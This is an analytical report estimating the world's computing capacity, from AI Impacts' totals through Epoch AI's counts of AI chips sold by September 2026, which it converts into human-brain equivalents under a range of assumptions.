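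This was less than Hilbert and López had counted for 2007, and the world had probably not lost computing power since then. AI Impacts therefore raised the bottom of the range to their 2007 figure. The final estimate is 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with the lower end from the inventory and the upper end from spending. It treats one instruction as roughly equal to one floating-point operation and does not specify a numerical precision.

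### A total the world could not have paid for

Spending figures are more useful for ruling out estimates of total capacity than for producing a precise one. In research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Naik (2014) guessed that all the world's computers running at full capacity could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s.

The lower figure is about what Hilbert and López's trend would give. If capacity doubles every 14 months, it doubles six times between 2007 and 2014, rising from 2 × 10^20 to 1.3 × 10^22. The higher figures may be partly due to a misreading. Naik took the inventory's 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second to be the work that general-purpose computers actually did in 2007, but Hilbert and López meant the most they could do. He guessed that computers were actually performing 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s in 2014, and put their full capacity a hundred times higher.

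AI Impacts checked what that much hardware would cost. A gigaFLOP/s that costs $3 and lasts three years costs $1 a year. Maintaining 10^22 FLOP/s, or 10^13 gigaFLOP/s, would therefore cost $10 trillion a year, about 13 percent of the world's annual output of roughly $80 trillion. Maintaining 10^24 FLOP/s would cost about 1,300 percent of world output.

Grace (2016) made the same check against wealth. She assumed that Naik's totals had tripled in the two years since he wrote, and found that the hardware would be worth between 40 and 4,000 percent of everything the world's people owned. She thought it unlikely that most of this capacity was in a few very large and unusually cheap projects, because her price data included supercomputers, and the Titan supercomputer did not seem to be cheaper per operation than the chips inside it.

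The argument is strong because it uses the lowest price AI Impacts could find, and Naik's totals would have cost even more at the prices people actually paid. A total of 10^22 was implausible in 2014 only because hardware was so expensive then. By the end of 2025, AI chips alone had passed that total at 16-bit precision.

### The missing growth

Rejecting Naik's figures also left a sharp slowdown in growth to explain. If the world had 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 2007 and no more than 1.5 × 10^21 at the end of 2015, its capacity grew at most 7.5-fold in about nine years. That is between 0 and 25 percent a year, after two decades of growth at 61 and 86 percent. AI Impacts suggested that prices might have been falling more slowly, or that people might have been spending less on hardware, but did not settle the question.

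AI Impacts' figures suggest that slowly falling prices limited the growth of capacity. To check the 2007 inventory, Grace used a price of $5 per billion instructions per second, which made the world's hardware worth about $1 trillion, or 1.5 percent of world output that year. The price for 2015 was $3 per billion FLOP/s. If the two units are interchangeable, as AI Impacts assumed, the price fell by only 40 percent in eight years, and capacity could not have kept growing at 86 percent a year without an enormous increase in spending. But the two prices come from different datasets and measure different operations, so part of the apparent slowdown may not be real.

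The starting point may also be too high. AI Impacts says Hilbert and López may have overestimated it, and any large error is most likely in their figure for GPUs. If the GPUs of 2007 had only a tenth of the capacity listed in the inventory, the world total that year was about 3 × 10^19. Growth from there to the top of AI Impacts' range would be about 54 percent a year, not far below the earlier rate for general-purpose computers.

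AI Impacts has since marked the 2016 page as out of date and warned that it may have been inaccurate even for 2015. It directs readers to a newer estimate that covers only GPUs and Google's TPUs.

### All GPUs and TPUs in early 2023

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) also starts from spending, but calculates each year separately. It multiplies the money spent on GPUs that year by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought and by the share of those GPUs still working, then adds up the results for all years. Each input has a low, middle and high value.

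| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU market | Exponential growth before 2017, none from 2022 to 2023 | Slow growth before 2017, fast growth after | No change from 2010 to 2017, exponential growth to 2023 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | Trend for machine-learning GPUs | Trend for all GPUs | Trend for the best-value GPUs |
| Average working life | 3 years | 6 years | Every GPU since 2010 still works |
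| Total (FLOP/s at FP32) | 1.40 × 10^21 | 3.95 × 10^21 | 7.71 × 10^21 |

The low total combines all the low inputs and the high total combines all the high ones, so the true figure could be inside the range even if one input is badly wrong.

There is little data on how long GPUs last. The best guess of six years rests on anecdotes, and the low figure comes from a study of the GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which wore out in about three years under heavy use. The market figures come from consulting firms that charge for their detailed reports, so AI Impacts could not be sure what the figures include. It inferred from a sample that they include graphics processors built into other products, such as Apple's. If they cover only GPUs sold separately, the total may be much too low.

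Google does not publish its number of TPUs, so AI Impacts started from the one data center whose capacity Google had disclosed, 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s in Oklahoma. It assumed that six others had the same number of chips, though some of those chips were older and slower. The resulting 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s is less than 1 percent of the combined best guess of 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The TPU figure is for a 16-bit format rather than FP32, but this hardly affects the total because the TPU share is so small.

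AI Impacts tested the total against the computation Google used to train PaLM, a large language model, over 64 days in 2022. The training run would have taken about 0.01 percent of the world's GPU and TPU capacity, which seemed plausible. This is a weak test, since 0.1 or 0.001 percent might have seemed plausible too. In December 2024 AI Impacts added a note that its figures probably reflect the chips' maximum speed.

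Measuring capacity in FP32 favours gaming cards over AI chips. In ordinary FP32 arithmetic, 20 million H100s would supply only a third of the best guess for the total capacity of all GPUs in early 2023.

The newer estimate still implies growth far below 86 percent a year. If instructions and FLOP/s are again treated as equal, capacity grew only about 21 percent a year, from 2 × 10^20 in 2007 to 4 × 10^21 in early 2023. At 86 percent a year, the total would have passed 10^24. The capacity of AI chips has grown much faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

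### More recent totals

Nobody has repeated Hilbert and López's inventory of computing, but some researchers have counted parts of the total. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-run research institute, counts servers. Its survey of computing power, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), estimates that China had 435 exaFLOP/s in 2023, or 31 percent of the world total, which implies about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s worldwide. CAICT based the figure for China on six years of shipments, which came to 21.9 million ordinary servers and 1.14 million AI servers. AI servers were about 5 percent of these machines, but AI computing made up two thirds of the country's capacity.

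The same survey gives only 230 exaFLOP/s for China's computing infrastructure, such as its data centers, so even a national total can nearly double depending on what it includes. PCs and phones would add to both figures. CAICT's *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (2021) counted only servers in its estimate of general-purpose computing.

The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* gives a far smaller total for 2023, about 30 exaFLOP/s, or 3 × 10^19. It uses FP64 and covers only public cloud services and the 500 fastest supercomputers. The supercomputers supply 5.2 exaFLOP/s. Most of the rest comes from the assumption, described in the newsletter as "a wild guess", that public clouds run 30 million servers at 500 gigaFLOP/s each. The estimate excludes companies' private data centers. It also excludes consumer devices, on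 the grounds that putting billions of phones and PCs to work on one problem would be too hard.

The newest figure for all hardware, 10^22 8-bit operations a second, is a guess by the economist DeLong (2026) in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*. He estimates that his Mac Studio desktop computer performs 10^14 operations a second, and supposes that this might be one hundred-millionth of the world's capacity. The figure must be too low, because the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could alone perform about 4 × 10^22 8-bit operations a second. DeLong allots only 4 × 10^20 to cloud services, supercomputers and companies' own servers, the capacity of about 200,000 H100s.

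His starting figure may be part of the problem. He attributes to Hilbert and López a total of 10^17 operations a second for 2006, but their figure for 2007 is 64 times as high for general-purpose computers alone and about 2,000 times as high with application-specific chips included.

DeLong may still be right that most of the world's capacity is in phones and personal computers. To match 4 × 10^22 operations a second, the devices of the world's 8 billion people would need to average 5 × 10^12 per person, a twentieth of what his desktop can do. A rough estimate in a reader's comment under AI Impacts' 2016 page assumes that the world had 4 billion personal computers and phones in 2021, each running at about 3 teraFLOP/s, a typical speed for a laptop's graphics chip. Those assumptions give a total of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, three times AI Impacts' best guess for all GPUs. (The comment gives 1.2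 × 10^19 because it converts teraFLOP/s wrongly.) The true figure is probably lower, since many phones are slower than laptops.

### Idle machines and mining chips

Most of this capacity is idle most of the time. Hilbert and López multiplied the capacity of general-purpose computers by the hours that people spend using them, and found that people used 6 to 9 percent of it. Even this is too high, because it counts a PC showing a web page as fully in use. In 2007, supercomputers had less than 0.5 percent of general-purpose capacity but 4 percent of the capacity in use, while servers and mainframes had 3 percent of the capacity and 11 percent of the capacity in use. DeLong guesses that in 2026 about 5 percent of the world's capacity is in intensive use at any moment.

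A total meant for comparison with brains should leave out the specialised chips that now do most Bitcoin mining, because they could not run a program that does a brain's work. They repeat one fixed calculation on whole numbers, so they have no true speed in FLOP/s. Naik mentions claims that Bitcoin mining already amounted to between 1 and 100 exaFLOP/s in 2014, but points out that nobody can use such chips for anything else. The inventory ends before Bitcoin began in 2009. AI Impacts' GPU total also leaves these chips out, but it probably includes graphics cards that miners bought, since it starts from total sales.

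## Counting the world's AI chips

AI chips are easier to count than computers in general, because a few companies design nearly all of them and most of those companies publish revenue figures every quarter. Epoch AI uses these figures, and other evidence where the figures are missing, to estimate how many chips each company has sold and their total computing power. It is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, the largest seller, and least confident in those for Amazon.

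### From revenue to computing power

The calculation for Nvidia in *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts with the revenue that the company reports for "compute", the part of its data-center business that excludes networking equipment such as cables and switches. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next nine months. A few percent of it is from software and cloud services, and the rest is from hardware.

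The researchers then split the revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about each one's sales. They divide each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips sold, then multiply that number by the chip's rating in H100e to get their total computing power.

The average price is hard to estimate because Nvidia does not publish it. Most of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, go into racks of 72. Estimates for a rack of B200s range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but some of that money pays for networking and other parts. You et al. settled on $33,000 to $42,000 for the chip itself. They added 10 to 20 percent for the B300 because it has more memory, which gives $38,000 to $49,000.

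They handle such ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90 percent interval.

### One chip in one quarter

Epoch AI publishes the results by chip and quarter. It lists about $39.5 billion of Nvidia chips sold in the third quarter of 2025, including $23.3 billion of B300s. At an average price of $43,000, that is about 541,000 B300s. Each performs about 5,000 teraFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, 2.53 times the H100's 1,979. Multiplying 541,000 by 2.53 gives 1.37 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

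The 90 percent interval runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, or from 1.16 million to 1.61 million H100e. Uncertainty about the price could explain most of this range, since $23.3 billion buys 612,000 chips at $38,000 each but only 475,000 at $49,000. The calculation treats the chip's speed as exact. The B300 is one of the better-documented chips, and the typical interval in the database is wider, with an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

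Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided a rare check on these estimates. In late 2025 he said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding sales to China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so his figure amounts to 3 million Blackwell chips. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

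If Huang's figures are exact and the missing Blackwells are all full-speed variants, the estimate is about 1.2 million H100e too low for Blackwell and 0.3 million too high for Hopper. The net error would be roughly 5 percent of all AI computing power sold by then. You and colleagues think Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper, slower Blackwell variants than assumed in the model, which would make the error smaller.

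The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it seems. In January 2026 the researchers fixed a coding error that had made prices too high. The corrected model gave more Hoppers than Huang had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions slightly to lower the count.

### Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips and networking together, and has said that custom AI chips make up about 65 to 70 percent of it. That implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion in custom chip revenue for 2024. Subtracting other customers' spending, including about $1 billion by Meta, leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

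You and colleagues estimate the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adding Broadcom's profit. They assume a gross margin of about 60 percent, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ 0.4, or $2,500. They estimate that the TPUv7 sells for about $12,000. Two outside estimates are close to this, but a third estimate is only $8,000, and at that price the same money would buy 50 percent more chips.

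The mix of TPU models matters even more than the price. In January 2026 the researchers consulted experts and revised their assumptions about how quickly Google switches to new models. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent, but their estimated computing power by 36 percent.

The method for AMD is similar to the one for Nvidia, except that AMD's accounts combine revenue from AI chips with revenue from ordinary server processors. AMD has said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, including more than $1 billion in the second quarter. Revenue for the other quarters is estimated from product launches and executives' comments.

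Amazon publishes no comparable revenue figure for its Trainium chips, so the estimate starts from data centers. Satellite images and company statements indicate that two data centers used by the AI company Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. You et al. guess that this was about half of all Trainium2s, and put the total at 2.5 million, plausibly between 2 million and 3 million. The quarterly figures are even rougher. Epoch AI's table spreads 500,000 Trainium2s evenly across 2024, although the chip only became available late that year.

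For Huawei, the researchers combine other analysts' counts of its Ascend chips, which disagree widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascends, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. The researchers use 800,000 because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail and the government's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Published speeds also vary, from 280 to 400 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision for the older of the two main models. The result for 2025 is about 530,000 H100e, small enough that even a large error would hardly change the world total.

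Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, another Chinese designer, which sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. Each chip equals only about 0.26 H100e, for a total of roughly 29,000 H100e.

### Who supplies the computing power

The table below shows the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates through September 2025 alongside sales for the following quarter from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same unit.

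| Designer | Sold from 2022 to September 2025 (million H100e) | Share | Sold in the fourth quarter of 2025 (million H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 | 64% | 2.96 | 66% |
| Google | 2.8 | 17% | 0.98 | 22% |
| Amazon | 1.5 | 9% | 0.22 | 5% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% | 0.23 | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.6 | 3% | 0.13 | 3% |
| Total | 16.5 | | 4.5 | |

The drop in Amazon's share may not be real. For the same fourth quarter, Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists 0.39 million H100e of Trainium2s, while Voronoi lists 0.22 million. The difference is large for Amazon but less than 4 percent of that quarter's worldwide sales.

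A company's share of the chips sold can differ greatly from its share of the computing power. Companies sold about 2.7 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia made 38 percent of them but supplied 61 percent of the computing power, while Amazon made 21 percent and supplied 10 percent. Nvidia's own chips also vary in power. The company sold about 1.5 million H20s, which it had slowed down to comply with US limits on exports to China, and together they supply about 220,000 H100e. A claim about "a million new chips" could therefore mean 150,000 H100e or 2.5 million.

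### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, gave a total of more than 15 million H100e. The later figure of about 20 million by the end of 2025 is higher mainly because the January data for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October, and partly because the upward revision for TPUs came after the release.

Both totals count chips sold, but a chip can sit in a warehouse or an unfinished building for months. The figure of 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 assumes a one-quarter delay, so it equals sales through September. Epoch AI calculates that a two-quarter delay would lower it to about 12 million.

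There is little evidence on the actual delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was down to weeks. But the delay that matters here starts when the chip designer records a sale, which can be before installation begins. For example, Nvidia may sell a chip to a server maker well before a data center receives it.

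### The total in late 2026

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, puts growth in quarterly sales at 2.5-fold a year, or about 26 percent a quarter. If that rate held, sales would have risen from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.7, 7.1 and 8.9 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Adding these three quarters to the 20 million already sold gives about 42 million by the end of September.

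A second calculation uses the growth rate of the whole stock, which was 2.6-fold a year according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If that rate applies to the year from September 2025, the total sold rose from 16 million H100e to about 42 million by September 2026. The two results are not independent, since both growth rates come from Epoch AI's sales data.

Google's supply is also consistent with these figures. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's total. That is 22 percent of the estimated 8.9 million for the quarter, the same share Google had at the end of 2025.

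Epoch AI also tracks large data centers through satellite images and building permits, which could provide a separate check. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that more than 60 sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. Dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives a world total of about 44 million H100e, which seems to confirm the estimate from sales.

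However, some of the 60 sites were still under construction, so the 12 million may include chips that were not yet running. Based on the sales estimate, with a delay of one quarter, only about 26 million H100e were running worldwide at the start of July, and 27 percent of that is 7 million. If the 12 million includes planned capacity and the 27 percent covers only running chips, dividing 12 million by 27 percent does not give a world total.

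Figures from later in the year are more useful. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the project's coverage at 44 percent of global AI computing power in September, across 86 sites. By late November it covered 99 sites, whose computing equipment had a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives both power and computing power for the largest ones:

| Data center | Power of computing equipment (megawatts) | Computing power (thousand H100e) |
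|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769 |

These five have about 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt. At the same ratio, all 99 sites would have about 17 million. If those sites hold 44 percent of the world's running chips, the world has about 39 million H100e in operation. If the 13 extra sites raised the coverage to 50 percent, the total would be about 34 million. It would also be lower if the smaller sites use older chips, which do less computing per watt. The sales estimate implies about 39 million running at the end of November with a delay of one quarter, and about 31 million with a delay of two.

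This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI needs an estimate of the world total to calculate that its satellite work covers 44 percent of it. Dividing the satellite count by that percentage mostly recovers that estimate. The satellite work still provides a rough minimum, since it places about 17 million H100e in known buildings.

A reasonable working total is therefore 40 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026, which is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision or 8 × 10^22 at 8-bit. Roughly 26 million to 33 million of the 40 million were running at that date, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one.

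### How much power the chips use

The chips in the January 2026 count would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, networking and cooling would roughly double that figure.

Newer chips do more work per watt, so power use grows more slowly than computing capacity. A B300 is rated at 1,400 watts, or about 550 watts per H100e, while an H100 is rated at 700 watts. At 550 to 700 watts per H100e, chips totaling 40 million H100e would need 22 to 28 gigawatts, and the data centers housing them would need 44 to 56 gigawatts.

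The data-center figures are consistent with this. Including cooling and other overheads, the 99 sites have a capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, and dividing by 44 percent gives about 46 gigawatts worldwide. Idle time and maintenance typically reduce average consumption to 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which would be about 28 to 37 gigawatts.

### What the count leaves out

The count leaves out some AI chips. Meta said in March 2026 that it had installed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has its own Maia chips, Intel sells a line called Gaudi, and smaller firms such as Cerebras and Groq sell specialised designs. Epoch AI thinks these together probably make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. It says it hasn't researched most of them in depth, and its estimate relies partly on the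 argument that it would be hard to miss another company as big as AMD in this market.

The count also starts late, in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the other designers. This makes little difference because earlier chips were fewer and slower. Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022, equivalent to 220,000 H100e. Two more years at that level would add about 1 percent to a total of 40 million H100e.

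The largest omission is hardware other than data-center AI chips, including gaming cards, phones, laptops and ordinary server processors. Epoch AI argues that these matter little for AI work. Close to 90 percent of Nvidia's recent revenue comes from data centers, and in 2025 that business took in about $200 billion of the roughly $800 billion the world spent on semiconductors.

Revenue is a poor measure of computing power because Nvidia charges far more than its chips cost to make. A B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for more than $30,000. Nvidia's share of revenue may therefore overstate its share of computing power, since a dollar spent on cheaper consumer chips may buy more computing power. Epoch AI's stronger argument is that ordinary processors are much worse at the parallel calculations that AI needs.

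## How many brains the world's hardware supplies

### The world's computers and one brain

Hilbert and López ended their 2011 paper, the first careful count of the world's computers, by comparing those computers to the human brain, in a passage quoted in UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future*. The world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. Hilbert and López describe this as "in the same ballpark area as the maximum number of nerve impulses" in a single human brain, which they put at 10^17 per second.

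The division gives 64 brains, so "ballpark" is a loose description. On Hilbert's website, Hilbert and López compare the computers of 2007 with 64 people and say that the total equalled one brain in 1999. The figure of 64 covers only general-purpose computers, although the website says it covers all computing devices. Including the inventory's application-specific chips raises the count to about 2,000 brains, but most of the increase comes from the unreliable figure for graphics processors.

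The figure of 10^17 is too high to be the number of times neurons fire each second. If all 100 billion neurons fired 1,000 times a second, about as fast as a neuron can, they would produce 10^14 impulses a second. But each impulse travels to many synapses, and with 1,000 synapses per neuron, 10^17 impulses would arrive at synapses each second. No brain has enough energy to sustain that rate. Carlsmith's range is 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second. At one instruction per arrival, the general-purpose computers of 2007 would match between 6,400 and 640,000 brains.

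### Grace's count for 2015

Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world’s hardware into AI minds?*, asked how many AI systems as capable as a person the world could run if each needed as much computing power as a brain. She used AI Impacts' estimate of all the world's hardware at the end of 2015, 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at an unspecified precision. For the brain, she used published estimates from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. AI Impacts sets out the divisions:

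2 × 10^20 ÷ 10^18 = 200 brains

1.5 × 10^21 ÷ 10^18 = 1,500 brains

1.5 × 10^21 ÷ (3 × 10^13) = 50 million brains

At the highest estimate for the brain, 10^25, all the world's hardware would have supplied at most 1/6,000 of one brain.

Grace's chart projects these counts into the future, but its caption swaps the "high" and "low" labels for world hardware. It gives the high value as 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and the low value as 1.5 × 10^21. Grace considers the line for a median brain and high hardware probably the most plausible. A reader relying on the caption would think this line starts at 200 brains, when high hardware should mean 1,500. The same caption appears on AI Impacts' own page.

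Most lines on the chart assume that hardware grows by 25 percent a year, and some assume 86 percent. The 200 to 1,500 brains of 2015 would have grown to about 2,200 to 16,500 by September 2026 at 25 percent, and to roughly 160,000 to 1.2 million at 86 percent. The AI chips sold by then supply about 40,000 brains of the same size at 16-bit precision, so growth has been faster than 25 percent a year even without counting any other hardware. However, part of the gain comes from the switch to 16-bit numbers, and AI Impacts' starting total may have been wrong.

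The published counts of 64 brains for 2007 and 200 to 1,500 for 2015 do not show a trend, because the 2007 count includes only general-purpose computers and uses 10^17 operations per second per brain, while the 2015 count includes all hardware and uses 10^18. At 10^15 per brain, the general-purpose computers of 2007 supply 6,400 brains, and all the hardware of 2015 supplies 200,000 to 1.5 million.

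### The count in September 2026

The table below divides the working total of 40 million H100e, the AI chips sold by the end of September 2026, by six values for the brain's computing capacity. The percentages give each resulting number of brains as a share of the world population, about 8.2 billion.

| FLOP/s per brain | Where the value comes from | Brains at 16-bit precision | Brains at 8-bit precision |
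|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's main range | 4 billion (49%) | 8 billion (98%) |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper limit for an efficient program | 400 million (4.9%) | 800 million (9.8%) |
| 10^15 | Working value | 40 million (0.49%) | 80 million (0.98%) |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 400,000 (0.0049%) | 800,000 (0.0098%) |
| 10^18 | Median of AI Impacts' collection | 40,000 (0.00049%) | 80,000 (0.00098%) |
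| 10^21 | Approximate energy limit | 40 (0.00000049%) | 80 (0.00000098%) |

At 16-bit precision, the world's 40 million H100e run at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s in total. At the working value of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that equals 40 million brains, which is about the population of Canada and 0.49 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. The number of brains matches the number of H100e because the 16-bit speed of an H100 happens to be almost the same as the working value for a brain.

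The largest count in the table uses 8-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The 40 million H100e together perform 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, that equals 8 billion brains, or 98 percent of the world's population. Reaching 100 percent would take about another million H100e, less than two weeks of sales at the estimated rate for the third quarter of 2026.

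Under the two assumptions most favourable to machines, the world's AI chips already match the combined raw computing power of all human brains. Both assumptions are optimistic but not absurd, since they appear in Carlsmith's study.

The counts cover only AI chips. If phones, PCs and all other computers together supplied as many operations as the AI chips do, every count would double. That is a small change for a brain count, less than a third of an order of magnitude.

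### Which input matters most

The working estimate of 40 million brains depends mainly on the computing power of a brain, the numerical precision, and the number of chips. These inputs differ greatly in how much they could change the estimate.

The uncertainty in the chip count is small by comparison. Epoch AI's estimates for single chips and quarters have twofold intervals, but the total is more certain because some of those estimates will be too high and others too low.

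Even if every error went in the same direction, the total would be only about 20 percent too high or too low. Epoch AI estimates that designers other than Amazon sold 3.5 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025. The low ends of its intervals add up to 2.8 million, and the high ends to 4.3 million. Applying the same percentage range to the working total gives about 32 million to 49 million H100e. Amazon's chips have no intervals, but they made up only a tenth of that quarter's computing power, so if the estimate of their number were off by half, the quarter's total would change by 5 percent.

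The total for September 2026 also relies on the assumption that sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Twofold growth would give 39 million H100e instead of 42 million, and threefold growth would give 44 million.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their working values.

| Input | Range tested | Brain-equivalents | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per brain | 10^13 to 10^17 | 4 billion to 400,000 | 10,000 |
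| FLOP/s per brain, wider range | 10^13 to 10^21 | 4 billion to 40 | 100 million |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit or 8-bit | 40 million or 80 million | 2 |
| AI chips sold | 32 million to 49 million H100e | 32 million to 49 million | 1.5 |
| Chips running or sold | 26 million to 40 million H100e | 26 million to 40 million | 1.5 |

Knowing exactly how many AI chips exist in the world would hardly narrow the answer. Even with a numerical precision chosen as well, uncertainty about how much computation the brain needs would leave a range of 10,000 to one. Learning that the brain needs between 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP/s would cut that range to 100 to one.

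The chip count matters much more for estimating growth, because the brain figure cancels out when one total is divided by another that uses the same figure. If the stock of hardware doubles, it supplies twice as many brains, whether each brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s or 10^21. Estimates of growth can therefore be fairly precise even though the number of brains is uncertain.

### Why the median and the mean disagree

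Dividing by a single median brain estimate hides much of this uncertainty. AI Impacts writes that, at the median estimate, turning all the world's hardware into minds would increase the number of minds by "at most about 0.00002%". The words "at most" cover uncertainty about the hardware, but not about the brain. In the next sentence, AI Impacts gives an increase of about 1 percent for the lowest brain estimate. If the lowest estimate is right, the median result is too low by a factor of 33,000.

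Averaging the results does not solve the problem, because the mean can be very different from the median. Suppose that the brain needs 10^13, 10^14, 10^15, 10^16 or 10^17 FLOP/s, and that each value is equally likely. At 16-bit precision, the 40 million H100e would supply 4 billion, 400 million, 40 million, 4 million or 400,000 brains. There are at least three ways to reduce this to one number:

| Calculation | Brain-equivalents |
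|---|---|
| Divide the stock by the mean brain figure, 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 1.8 million |
| Divide the stock by the median brain figure, 10^15 FLOP/s | 40 million |
| Divide the stock by each brain figure, then take the mean of the results | 890 million |

All three answers use the same chips and the same beliefs about the brain, but the highest is almost 500 times the lowest. The mean brain figure is high because 10^17 is much larger than the other four values. The mean number of brains is high because of the lowest value. If a brain needs only 10^13 FLOP/s, the chips supply 4 billion brains, and that possibility accounts for 90 percent of the mean.

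The gap grows quickly as the range widens. One common way to describe uncertainty over several powers of ten is a lognormal distribution, in which the exponent follows a bell curve. If the exponent has a standard deviation of s, then:

mean number of brains = median number of brains × e^((s × ln 10)² ÷ 2)

If the brain figure has a median of 10^15 FLOP/s and a standard deviation of one power of ten, it has about a 95 percent chance of lying between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The formula then gives a mean of about 570 million brains, 14 times the median of 40 million. With a standard deviation of two powers of ten, the median stays the same, but the mean is about 40,000 times as large as the median. That is 1.6 trillion brains, nearly 200 times the number of people alive.

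That figure shows a problem with the method. It comes almost entirely from the far end of the bell curve, where a brain would need less computing power than an old mobile phone provides, and the choice of curve wasn't based on evidence about that region. The three brain values on Grace's chart cause a milder version of the same problem. With equal weight on each and the higher hardware figure for 2015, the median is 1,500 brains and the mean is about 17 million.

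The mean is still the right quantity for some purposes, such as planning for a cost that rises in proportion to the number of brain-sized programs the world's chips could run, because it takes into account the one-in-five chance of 4 billion. But its reliability depends on the evidence for the lowest brain figures. Byrnes's unexplained extra factor of 100, for example, would lower the brain figure to 10^12 FLOP/s. Giving that value a 5 percent chance, and sharing the other 95 percent equally among the original five, raises the mean from 890 million to 2.8 billion but leaves the median unchanged.

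Probabilities avoid this problem, because a probability about how much computing power a brain needs is also a probability about how many brains the hardware could supply. If Carlsmith's probabilities are right, it is more likely than not that the AI chips sold by September 2026 could supply at least 40 million brains at 16-bit precision, and more than 90 percent likely that they could supply at least 40 brains.

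## How much one year's new hardware changes the total

The estimate of one brain's computing capacity cancels out of any growth rate, so the percentage change in the machine total over a year depends only on last year's stock, this year's additions and the share of the old stock that went out of use.

### The stock equation

At the end of a year, the stock consists of the hardware that survived from the year before plus the hardware that companies added:

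stock this year = (1 − retirement rate) × last year's stock + additions

The retirement rate is the share of last year's stock lost during the year. Suppose a stock of 100 units loses 10 percent and gains 200 new units. It ends the year at 90 + 200 = 290 units, so its growth factor is 2.9. The 90 survivors are 31 percent of the new total, and the remaining 69 percent is less than a year old. The general formula is:

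share under a year old = 1 − (1 − retirement rate) ÷ growth factor

| Growth of the stock in a year | No retirement | 10% retired | 30% retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 25% | 20% | 28% | 44% |
| Doubles | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| Grows 2.6-fold | 62% | 65% | 73% |
| Triples | 67% | 70% | 77% |

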